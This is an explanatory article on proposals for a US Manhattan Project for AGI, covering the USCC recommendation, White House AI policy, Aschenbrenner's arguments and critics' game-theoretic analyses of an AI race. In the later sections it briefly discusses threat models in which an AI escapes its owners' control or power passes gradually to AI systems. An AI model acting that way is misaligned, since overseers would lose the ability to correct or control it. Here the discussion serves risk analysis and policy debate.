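# Calls for a Manhattan Project for AGI and the risk that declaring a race starts one

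## What would a Manhattan Project for AGI mean?

A Manhattan Project for AGI would be a crash program to build artificial general intelligence. The state would fund it and put that goal ahead of cost and other uses of the same resources. The name comes from the American program that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1946. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended such a program.

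Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as capable humans, though definitions vary. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) defines it as AI that reaches at least human level in every cognitive domain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that at least matches the most competent humans, but only on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

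### Why coming first might matter

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes months or less, and a slow one takes years or decades. The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research better still. Rendall and colleagues add that the loop could also include hardware, with AI improving chips and the capacity to make them. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technological development would be more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

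A toy calculation shows why the speed of progress matters so much between rivals. Suppose two countries follow the same path, one of them L months behind the other, and capability (however measured) doubles every T months. The leader's systems are then 2^(L/T) times as capable as the follower's. With a six-month lead and a doubling time of two years, the leader's systems are about 19% more capable, which a rival would dislike but could tolerate. With the same lead and a doubling time of one month, they are 64 times as capable. A real takeoff would presumably not be a clean exponential, but the same lead can be a nuisance or a catastrophe for the rival depending on how fast both sides are progressing.

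The far end of that scale is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Some of the analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite worry that superintelligence could cancel an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart such schemes and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect spies to erase any lead quickly, and sceptics of the whole picture point out that brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production. These doubts are serious, but a government that gives a fast takeoff even a modest probability still has a reason to care who gets there first.

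### The project of 1942–46

In 1939 some leading scientists began to fear that Germany might be building an atomic weapon. President Roosevelt gave secret, tentative approval for an American bomb in January 1942 and final approval that December. The Army Corps of Engineers ran the project under General Leslie Groves. Because nobody knew which production method would succeed, the Army pursued two at once. It enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and made plutonium at Hanford, Washington, while a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapons. The government would be the only customer, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), written for Congress as it considered a similar push on energy, describes the goal as "clear and singular".

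The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, compared with an early estimate of $148 million for the first three years. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Alex Wellerstein (2013), a historian of nuclear secrecy, puts the total at a little under 1% of US spending on the war. People who invoke the project today more often cite its share of the economy in the peak year, 0.4% of GDP, a Congressional Research Service figure. The Service dates the peak to 1946, which looks wrong for spending. Monthly figures from the official history, which Stan Norris posted in a comment under Wellerstein's article, show spending of $939 million in 1944 and $281 million in 1946. The 0.4% figure still holds for 1944, when American output was roughly $225 billion.

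The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, and popular accounts usually give a rounded version of this number. It understates how many people worked on the project, because turnover was high, averaging 20% a month among construction workers at Hanford. Using the project's personnel records, Wellerstein puts hires at about 610,000 through the end of 1946 and estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb up to August 1945, roughly one American in 250. The National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project* gives a total of well over 600,000 people, which is probably somewhat high because some people were hired more than once. Most workers built or operated the plants. Los Alamos, the part that films are about, employed a couple of thousand at most.

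Very few of these people knew what they were making, and few members of Congress knew either. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding for a project that, by Groves's account, they were still uninformed about. The public learned of it on August 6, 1945, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima.

### What carries over to AI

Of the Manhattan Project's features, fear of a rival carries over most easily to AGI, with China in Germany's place. It also deserves the most suspicion, because Germany's bomb effort turned out to be far smaller than America's.

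Levin and Maas estimated that a project on the Manhattan Project's scale, at 0.4% of American GDP, would have cost about $80 billion a year in 2020. Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, has since put the figure at $100 billion. By comparison, the Large Hadron Collider cost about $475 million a year to build. In the 1940s only the Treasury could provide such sums, but private investors now can too. In *Against historic normalization*, the economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) reports a colleague's observation that halting the Manhattan Project would not have noticeably affected the stock market, whereas halting the AI boom could crash it. Anyone proposing a Manhattan Project for AI therefore has to explain what public money would buy that private money is not already buying.

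The Manhattan Project's workforce only partly resembles the one an AGI project would need. Both efforts put most of their resources into physical plant and rely on a small group of researchers. Levin and Maas note, however, that computing needs less concentrated infrastructure than physics experiments did, so an AI program could spread over many sites and leave the researchers where they already work. It might consist of little more than secret support for existing companies.

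Secrecy is the feature of the original Manhattan Project that least fits the way people use the phrase. An essay from the Federation of American Scientists calls secrecy the project's overriding factor, which affected every other policy, and concludes that a public call for a new Manhattan Project contradicts itself. Nobody campaigned in public for an atomic bomb; Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote a private letter. An American official who announces a Manhattan Project for AGI gives up the secrecy that kept the first one from alarming its rival, and much of the argument in later sections follows from that.

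Recent critics focus on state command. Private contractors such as DuPont and Chrysler did much of the wartime work, as a December 2025 commentary in the *South China Morning Post* concedes, but the federal government was in charge of them. The commentary describes Washington's role in AI today as that of a tenant. Tooze attributes the change to "political economy". In the *Financial Times* column behind the newsletter, which *Al Bayan* ran in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* (2026), Tooze treats the Manhattan Project as the model of state industrial policy and traces AI to the commercial logic of search engines and advertising algorithms. Technology companies first funded AI with their own cash, then turned to Wall Street as the race to AGI intensified. Its leading figures are therefore businesspeople with enormous conflicts of interest. When the heads of OpenAI and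 Anthropic warn of existential risk, many listeners suspect them of seeking regulation that would protect their position, a suspicion nobody had reason to hold about Oppenheimer.

Tooze also objects to the comparison's reassuring mood. He argues that people who are unsure where they stand turn to history for a story whose ending they know, and in this one the right side got the bomb and won the war. The early bombs could destroy a city, but the danger to civilization as a whole came with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, so that is the better comparison for anyone who takes Silicon Valley's talk of extinction seriously.

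Rebecca Gibbons (2026) is less dismissive in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, although according to the article's subtitle, nuclear analogies misdirect AI policy. Gibbons finds one real parallel in the concentration of authority. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of a leading AI company can more or less alone decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. The parallel does not extend to how the harm happens, because a warhead kills directly and within the hour, while a released model does its damage later, through people who misuse it. The Manhattan Project sold nothing to the public, so its managers had no reason to consider customers.

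The analogy seems weakest when it comes to the goal. The Trinity test of July 1945 settled whether the bomb worked. AGI has no such test, and a few researchers maintain that it has already arrived, while others who use the same word expect it in a decade. AGI also may not be a single thing that a government could build and own. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* (undated) compares AI to electricity, which every tank and missile factory depends on but no state built through a crash program. Private inventors and firms spread it, and governments bought it like everyone else. The Congressional Research Service compared the bomb project with the federal energy research that followed the oil shocks of the 1970s, which may be an even closer parallel to AGI. That research had several conflicting goals, and its products had to sell on a market. It cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars over 35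 years, more than five times as much as the bomb, and observers have generally judged it less successful.

Believers in fast takeoff can reply that if recursive self-improvement works, the program only needs to build a system that can do AI research on its own, and everything else follows from that. On that view, the goal is nearly as definite as a bomb. Whether the analogy fits therefore depends partly on one's view of takeoff, which makes it a poor way to persuade anyone who does not already believe in a fast one.

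Scholars still use the comparison despite these disagreements. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. It defends the practice, arguing that a precedent can inform policy even where the technologies differ substantially.

### When money can buy speed

Levin and Maas asked when a crash program could work at all. They argued that if the United States had put 40% of its GDP into military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody would have known what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists had broken the problem into pieces, such as separating isotopes and shaping explosive lenses, that separate teams could work on at the same time.

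They describe the difference in terms of "surface area", meaning how readily a problem divides into parts that many people can work on at once. When the surface area is small, progress depends on a few theoretical breakthroughs that have to come in order, and extra staff hardly help. As it grows, more money speeds up progress. The field is on the "runway" once a very large budget could finish the job within several years. A crash program that starts earlier wastes its money. They think this happened to the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Pentagon's research agency spent about $100 million a year between 1983 and 1993 in pursuit of something like AGI. A runway may also never appear, because one last cheap insight could turn existing technology into AGI overnight.

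To judge where the field stands, Levin and Maas proposed watching six things:

- whether researchers have a list of sub-problems that would add up to AGI
- whether they know how performance grows with computing power, data and other inputs
- how far progress depends on capital rather than rare talent
- how many approaches they can try in parallel
- how quickly experiments give results
- how the best-informed laboratories and governments behave

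In 2020 Levin and Maas gave the last of these a lot of weight. Five technology companies were each spending over $10 billion a year on research and development, but no AI laboratory had a multibillion-dollar annual budget, and they concluded that the field had most likely not reached the runway. Since then private investors have supplied as much money as Levin and Maas thought only a few states could. AI systems now write most of the leading laboratories' code and do a growing share of their research. Rendall and colleagues see the crucial role of AI coding agents as the early stages of the self-improvement loop. When software does the research, a bigger computing budget buys more research.

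While every government believes that no budget could deliver AGI soon, each gives up little by holding back. Once one of them believes otherwise, Levin and Maas expect a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. They also expect each side to reason that if it can sprint, so can the other, and to start early even while the science remains uncertain. Believing that the runway exists could thus set off a race before it does. Governments also watch one another's AI policy, and a sudden nationalist turn is, on the sixth signal, evidence that someone has private information about the runway.

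A race declaration is a public statement by officials or influential people that their country is or should be racing a rival to AGI. It is about as strong a signal of intent to race as a country can send. One question is whether such a declaration can start a race with a rival that was not already racing. Another is what a government should say about its takeoff beliefs if they can influence a rival. These are its views on how soon takeoff will come, how fast it will be, and what the first to reach it would gain.

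## What has Washington been urged to build, and what has it built?

The bluntest official American declaration of an AGI race came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which can only give advice. In its *2024 Report to Congress*, sent on November 19, 2024, the commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of its ten key recommendations.

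Congress created the commission in October 2000, around the time it was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization, to monitor how trade with China affected national security. Congressional leaders of both parties choose its twelve members, who hold about six hearings a year and publish a very long report. Their formal role ends there, and they cannot fund a program or order an agency to start one. They do have some influence. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, an interview with two of them, commissioner Michael Kuiken credits the commission with the idea behind the BIOSECURE Act, a bill on Chinese biotechnology companies. The Reuters story on the 2024 report mentions the commission's reputation for hawkishness.

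All twelve members voted for the 2024 report, but they were voting on a package of 32 recommendations, which also covered online shopping imports and tax breaks for investors in Chinese companies. The vote shows only that no commissioner objected to the AGI recommendation strongly enough to oppose the whole report.

### What the commission asked for

The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equaled people in every domain would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, which is close to what most writers call superintelligence. The program's purpose is to reach AGI first, but Congress could not tell from this definition when it had succeeded, and a Chinese official could reasonably read the definition as a plan to build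 superintelligence.

The commissioners named two specific actions. One was to give the executive branch broad authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress normally funds the government a year at a time, but a data center takes years to pay for itself. A company can more easily decide to build one if the government has committed to being a customer for several years.

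The other was a "DX rating" for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the government can attach a rating to an order, and the supplier must then fill it ahead of ordinary commercial orders. DX is the higher of the two ratings, so DX orders also take priority over orders with the lower one. The Pentagon reserves it for a few programs, such as nuclear missile submarines. A manufacturer would have to fill a DX-rated order for AI chips before a private buyer's earlier order. This part of the proposal most resembles the original Manhattan Project. Within days of taking over the bomb project in September 1942, General Groves got the War Production Board's permission to use its top priority rating.

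The recommendation specifies no budget, deadline or lead agency, and it does not cover safety or secrecy. Kuiken, who proposed the idea to the other commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the program would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He described the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program as contracts with industry too. Both did use contractors, but Washington was in command of the wartime ones, while Kuiken's version sounds more like a very large government purchase.

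Axios also asked whether people could lose control of AGI. Kuiken acknowledged risks along the way and said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. His answer addressed who should have AGI more than whether people could control it. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, was more worried that the United States would be complacent while China surged ahead.

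### The evidence that China was racing

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, supplied the factual premise. "China is racing towards AGI," he told Reuters in a story ThePrint carried, adding that it was critical to take the Chinese "extremely seriously". His practical suggestion was much more modest than a Manhattan Project. He said energy was a bottleneck for training large models, and faster permits for data centers were one way for government and industry to work together.

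The same day, the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission was calling for a race on thin evidence. Lovely found only a handful of references to AGI in the nearly 800-page report, all in passages recommending that the United States build it. Lovely asked why, if the commissioners had solid evidence for Helberg's claim, they had left it out, and also complained of technical errors.

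The report's executive summary largely supports the main charge. Its introduction reviews China's conduct in 2024 at length, from missile tests to loans in Africa, but never mentions AGI. It mentions AI once, in a list of industries that Beijing subsidizes, alongside aviation, batteries, robotics and chips. The recommendation cites no Chinese program, budget or statement. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the closest thing to a comparison, a line in the full report saying that the two countries are "neck and neck" in critical technologies, with the leader varying by technology. That line is about technologies in general, and two countries could be level in batteries and quantum sensors without either trying to build AGI.

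The double definition is the error that matters. The commission may also have misused a verb, which would be embarrassing but harmless. The trade publication MeriTalk quoted it as writing that AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, but the word in the executive summary is "surpass".

The commissioners might have known more than they printed, since they received classified briefings and can put sensitive findings in a classified annex. But Kuiken's account to Axios makes this defense less persuasive. He told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies for a warning. Kuiken, who wrote the proposal, was arguing for precaution without evidence of a Chinese program, whereas Helberg presented the public with a factual claim about China. The precautionary argument has some merit, because waiting for proof can be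 fatal if takeoff is fast. But it would have supported the same recommendation whatever China was doing, and an adviser in Beijing could apply it just as easily to the United States.

Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, disputed the premise of a race to AGI, testifying to a House committee in April 2026 that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

### Earlier and later calls

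The phrase was circulating in Washington before the commission used it. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a government AGI project in a widely read essay. A month later *The Washington Post* reported that allies of Donald Trump, then a candidate for president, had drafted an executive order on AI that would launch a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology. It would also have cut regulation and set up industry-led agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries. The draft as reported did not single out AGI as the goal, and the plural suggests that the phrase just meant ambitious defense programs.

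The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), published a year after the commission recommended an AGI program, contains no public recommendation for one. It opens with a proposal to merge the offices that handle sanctions and export controls. Its AI recommendations concentrate on chips. The commissioners wanted tracking technology in the most advanced chips. They also proposed that Chinese customers rent chips above a certain performance threshold through the cloud instead of buying them. They gave no reason for leaving the AGI program off the public list, though it might still be included in some form in a classified recommendation on advanced technology competition with China.

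The commission still applied the reasoning behind it to another field, quantum computing. It asked Congress to adopt a "Quantum First" national goal for 2030, with significant funding, because quantum computers could break much of the encryption that now protects communications. For that recommendation, the commissioners wrote that they presumed "that China is actively racing" toward such machines and is probably hiding its most advanced work. They also warned that coming first could have irreversible consequences. Kuiken's argument about AGI is similar, but here the commission said that it was making a presumption. Codebreaking also has the clear test of success that AGI lacks.

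In the same list, the commission proposed a factory for building drones quickly, which the government would own and a contractor would run, as at wartime Hanford. So the commissioners had no objection in principle to state ownership, but they proposed it for a product that people already know how to make.

By 2026 the commission's attention had moved further from AGI. The USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper from March, restates the 2024 definition but mainly argues that Chinese companies can use cheap open models in factories across the country, collect data from that use, and improve the models with it. Since this takes less computing power than training the largest models, American chip controls might limit China's access to chips and still not stop it. A crash program for AGI would do little to stop it either, unless AGI came soon enough to make everything else irrelevant.

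The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), released on November 18, has a chapter on China's bid to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to finished models. A Chinese-language summary by Radio Free Asia (2026) describes the main AI proposals among the report's 30 recommendations. One would require independent security reviews and time-limited permits before anyone in the United States could use Chinese open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) in critical infrastructure and other sensitive settings. Another would make companies that export advanced AI chips to China certify that the sales do not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs. The summary mentions no AGI program. The idea seems to have faded under Schriver and Kuiken, the two commissioners who had defended it to Axios and who were by then the commission's chair and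 vice chair.

Committees in Congress were moving the same way. The first set of recommendations in a November 2026 report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) is headed "Build the American Alternative". This means an alternative to cheap Chinese open-weight models, though the heading sounds like a return to 2024. The committee found those models in wide use across the American economy, with no American competitor at the price and performance that customers want. The chairmen's foreword compares the situation to Huawei's telecom equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was affordable and worked, and which Congress later had to pay billions to remove. The chairmen fear dependence on a supplier, a danger that grows gradually, that ordinary industrial policy can address, and that people can take seriously without believing in takeoff.

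### What the government did

Congress has not created the program that the commission recommended. Instead, its defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to form a steering committee on the future of AI, whose tasks include studying AGI and what rivals are doing about it. The committee might one day recommend a crash program, but legislatures also set up such committees when they are undecided.

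The White House took up the language of a race much more eagerly. In July 2025 it published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, whose opening sentence puts the United States in "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The plan lists more than 90 actions for federal agencies, including removing regulations, speeding up permits for data centers and power plants, encouraging open models, tightening chip export controls, and selling American AI to allies. It has no budget of its own, leaves the building to private companies, and does not make AGI its goal. It defines winning as having the largest AI ecosystem, which would let the United States set standards and gain economic and military benefits. This is a contest for market share with no finish line, and coming second would be a setback the United States could survive.

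The plan is a prominent declaration of a race, but it commits the government to very little that a crash program would involve. Its title does not make this clear. The plan has much more in common with Helberg's suggestion about data center permits than with the recommendation he was defending.

The Genesis Mission comes closer to the Manhattan Project, at least in name. President Trump launched it by executive order on November 24, 2025, calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order put the Department of Energy in charge. The department and several of its national laboratories grew out of the bomb program. The department must connect the laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a single platform, train AI models for science on it, and build AI agents that can test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The order names fields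 such as nuclear energy, biotechnology, critical materials, quantum science and semiconductors. It gave the department 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them. The department says it aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

The mission differs from a crash program for AGI most obviously in money. The order provided none and made the work depend on what Congress appropriates. In December 2025 the department announced initial investments of a little over $320 million. Levin and Maas estimated that a program on the Manhattan Project's scale would cost about 250 times that amount each year. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the department can also draw on supercomputers and staff that it already pays for, but the gap is still large.

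The aims differ as well. The Genesis Mission uses AI to speed up science, and it relies on the companies that build the most capable models. The department signed agreements with two dozen organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If one of them built AGI, the mission would be an early customer. The companies' own research is a much more direct route to recursive self-improvement, the loop that believers expect to lead to takeoff, and they are spending far more on it. But a believer could fairly argue that a platform for automating research, with semiconductors on its list, is not so far from that loop, which is a reason to watch what the platform ends up doing.

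The American government has now borrowed the commission's language of a race and a Manhattan Project without building the national AGI program that the commission described. If words alone can alarm a rival, the United States has taken that risk without getting the program in return. A Chinese analyst who read the Genesis order closely would find a modest science program, but one who saw only the headline might not realize that.

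### From funding to ownership

By late 2026, part of the debate had moved on to whether the state should own the leading AI companies. Some supporters of nationalization were concerned about public safety rather than China. They argued that private ownership lets companies under commercial pressure decide what to build and release, while the public bears the risk.

That proposal differs from the commission's, though both would give Washington a much larger role. A crash program is meant to reach a goal sooner. A government that owned the laboratories could speed up their work, slow it down or stop it, and someone worried about safety might well want it slowed or stopped. The commission's plan would also have left the companies private and given them more money.

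Adam Thierer, a policy analyst known for the book *Permissionless Innovation*, and David Sacks, the investor who helped write the AI Action Plan as Trump's AI adviser, both oppose government control. Sacks's position shows that someone can see a race with China without supporting a state program. The Action Plan proposes to compete with China by reducing government interference in AI companies, and nationalization would increase it. On that view, a Manhattan Project could cause the United States to lose the race.

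Supporters of nationalization on safety grounds also have to consider how it would look from abroad. If Washington took over its AI laboratories to slow them down, officials in Beijing would see the United States putting its most advanced technology companies under federal command, which is also what a government preparing to race would do. Washington would find it very hard to prove its safety motive without some way to show what went on inside the laboratories.

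## What is the case for a crash program, and what is the case against?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for an American AGI project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. *The Free World Must Prevail* makes the military argument, *Lock Down the Labs* makes the argument about espionage, and *IV. The Project* forecasts that Washington will take over. Aschenbrenner calls the forecast "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that he expects the takeover whether or not anyone wants it. But he also calls a government project the only sane option and wants it to start early. Most critics have responded to that recommendation.

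### The argument in five premises

1. The first country to reach superintelligence with a lead of a year or two, or perhaps only months, will be able to overpower every rival, including nuclear-armed ones.
2. China can compete for that lead and will try to, once its leaders understand the stakes.
3. Private companies cannot protect their models and research from Chinese spies, and a government project could.
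4. A country with a comfortable lead can slow down at dangerous moments. A country with a narrow lead cannot.
5. No treaty will hold while the race is close, but a country that has clearly won can offer its rivals terms that they will accept.

The first premise rests on a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War. Aschenbrenner credits the American-led coalition with a 20-to-30-year lead in military technology. In a 100-hour ground war, the coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army, lost more than 3,000. If automated researchers fit a century of military progress into a decade, a two-year lead would equal about 20 years of progress at the old pace.

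The essays argue that China could catch up quickly if it tried, though they do not claim that it was already racing in 2024. Its chips cost perhaps two or three times as much for the same performance, but in a decade it had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. It could also steal trained models, which are files of numbers, and the research secrets behind them, which Aschenbrenner thinks could be worth as much as a tenfold or hundredfold increase in computing power. He cites a security expert who believed that China could probably steal an AGI even after a private crash effort on security, and that only something like a government project could reduce the chance of theft to below 10 percent.

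He expects the project to be a joint venture between the AI companies, the cloud providers and the government, much like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the project would be under way by sometime between late 2026 and 2028. An early reply in Lawfare disputed the timeline that makes this urgent. That objection looks weaker now that AI systems write most of the leading laboratories' code.

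The first two premises are reasons to hurry, but they also support faster permits for data centers, which is roughly what the White House chose. The third is a reason for state involvement, but in the form of guards, vetting and sealed buildings, which a government could impose without speeding anything up. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts that AI will soon automate all cognitive jobs and become essential to military competition, but denies that a state takeover follows.

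The case for a crash program depends on the claim that treaties will fail, since neither country would need to win if both could agree to hold back. It also depends on the claim that a lead would improve safety, because otherwise the winner might build something that nobody controls. Both claims rest on the premise that a lead of a few months could be decisive. On this account, treaties are fragile because a country could gain that lead by cheating.

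### Would the winner dominate?

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe AI progress as a series of capability levels. Advocates of racing seem to assume that some level N lets its holder overpower anyone at level N−1. But level 30 may beat level 15 and not level 29, in which case dominance would require a wide gap. Followers can close a gap by stealing the leader's model or training their own on its answers, and following is easier than leading if extra computing power brings diminishing returns.

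Advocates reply that recursive self-improvement could give one developer a wide lead before others had time to steal anything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that dominance requires someone to control the leading systems, and that very fast self-improvement makes such control less likely. That lowers the odds of an American victory, but it would do little to reassure a government that expected the same process to start in China.

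James Fearon argues that getting AGI first would not allow a country to invade a nuclear power if its own cities remained vulnerable to nuclear attack. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, a collection of papers from the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Even if AGI produced a perfect missile defence, a threatened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. It could also disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and its generals could choose between plans by tossing a coin, which no intelligence can predict without information it does not have. A disarming first strike would also have to work the first time, with no realistic rehearsal.

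Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to invent methods of war that nobody can yet imagine, and Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about these methods to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon responds that if people may assume superintelligence has any power they like, policy discussion becomes impossible, and nobody could trust even their own government with such a machine. Decisive weapons that nobody can describe are a poor basis for spending decisions, but Fearon's countermeasures are also guesses, and a cautious government would not stake its survival on either.

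### War, control and power at home

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know this, then examine what else would follow.

If an American project would end China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, China has reason to attack the data centers or chip factories before the project succeeds. Katzke and Futerman see three reasons China might not attack. China might not understand the stakes, but then the United States has nobody to race. The United States might hide the project, but the project's power use, supply chains and staff would probably give it away. Or China might hold off because it expects to win, but then the race is close and leaves no margin for safety. The comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wants would therefore give China the most reason to strike.

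Aschenbrenner expects strong incentives for a first strike and wants the government to defend the data centers. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that war would follow. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the program, and it is hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and visible signs of runaway self-improvement might lead a state to take a similar risk. War is one of the three risks in their paper's title. Another is being overtaken, because at most one side can win and it might not be the United States. Aschenbrenner's second premise, that China could outbuild America, supports this concern because China could then also win the race.

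The third risk is loss of control, which Katzke and Futerman discuss without estimating how likely it is. They argue that a system strong enough to defeat China's forces would also be strong enough to defeat its owner's. To defeat every army and every other AI system, it would probably have to improve extremely fast, and the faster it improves, the less time there is to develop and check methods of control.

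Even a system that obeys its operators would give them a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. Aschenbrenner uses a version of this point to argue for a government project. He thinks a company's chief executive with superintelligence could stage a coup, and he trusts the constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders more than he trusts a company's board. That is a persuasive reason to prefer a government project to a company's. But he also warns that a dictator could command a robotic army that never disobeys, and an American president with such an army would not need the generals' consent either. Katzke and Futerman would prefer that nobody build the system yet.

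### Can a lead buy safety?

Aschenbrenner gives the example of a six-month pause in the middle of takeoff to check that the systems are safe. A country two years ahead of its rival could pause and still be ahead, but one with a two-month lead would keep going for fear of what its rival would do with the time. This is the advocates' best reply to people who warn that racing is reckless, because a race that is already happening becomes more dangerous as the gap between the countries narrows.

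Miles Brundage's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues shows that competition already affects how cautious AI companies are. By the companies' own reports, outside testers typically got days or weeks to test new models, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others relaxed theirs. A point in favour of a merged national project is that it would end the rivalry among American companies, though it would leave the rivalry with China.

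Racing to build a lead also leaves less time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose that racing doubles the speed of development, which gives safety researchers half as long to work with each generation of models. If superintelligence would take six years at an ordinary pace and three in a race, a winner who spent all of a two-year lead on safety would have had five years in total, one fewer than without a race. Those last two years would probably be more useful than earlier ones, because researchers could study, and get help from, systems close to the dangerous ones. With a two-month lead, the total would be barely over three years. An advocate can fairly object that safety researchers would not have had six years anyway if China would have finished in four.

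Technical safety work would address only part of the danger. Of the five kinds of catastrophe that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list, only one begins with an AI system whose goals conflict with its makers'. The others include deliberate misuse, preventive war, and a gradual handover of power to AI systems that each follow instructions. Preventing those takes laws and agreements between governments, and faster computers would not necessarily bring these about sooner.

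Aschenbrenner's plan also requires a US lead long enough to allow a pause for safety work and still bring China to the table afterward. If the United States used 12 months of a 24-month lead on safety, it would have only 12 left to bargain with. Someone would also have to decide to use the lead this way, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would, since the Trump administration has sought AI dominance while showing little interest in whether a superintelligence would do what people intended.

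### Is restraint available?

The table shows where the disagreement over treaties lies. In the first column of numbers, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. The second column gives their own view, which accounts for the risks of racing and their doubts about the benefits of winning. Higher numbers are better for the country in question, and only the order of the numbers matters in those two columns.

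| Outcome for one country | Case for racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that on their revised numbers racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the better choice whatever the rival does. This is true only because racing and restraint are now equally good if the rival holds back. If the rival races, racing is still better, so a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would race. To break the tie, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to the benefits of cooperation itself, such as joint work on safety and on preventing misuse.

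Katzke and Futerman reach a much stronger result because they describe an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. Each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and races only if it expects the other to race. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, then on their numbers restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better whenever p is above one in nine, so inspections could be far from perfect and still be enough. But the numbers are only illustrative, and the result is sensitive to the value of racing while the rival holds back. If that value rises from 2 to 9, a country needs to be more than 50% confident that its rival will hold back. If it rises to 11, racing is better however confident the country is.

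The main question, then, is how much a country would gain by dominating a rival that was leaving it alone. Katzke and Futerman assume that states care above all about survival. Such a state would gain almost nothing from dominance, and would risk war and losing control of the AI to get it. A government that wanted more than survival might think those risks worth taking. American advocates suspect that Beijing has such ambitions, and Chinese officials who read about "global dominance" in the White House's AI plan could suspect the same of Washington.

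Fear of a rival can be enough to make a country build superintelligence, even without ambition. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally disastrous, so it goes ahead. An agreement would reverse that decision only if it reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

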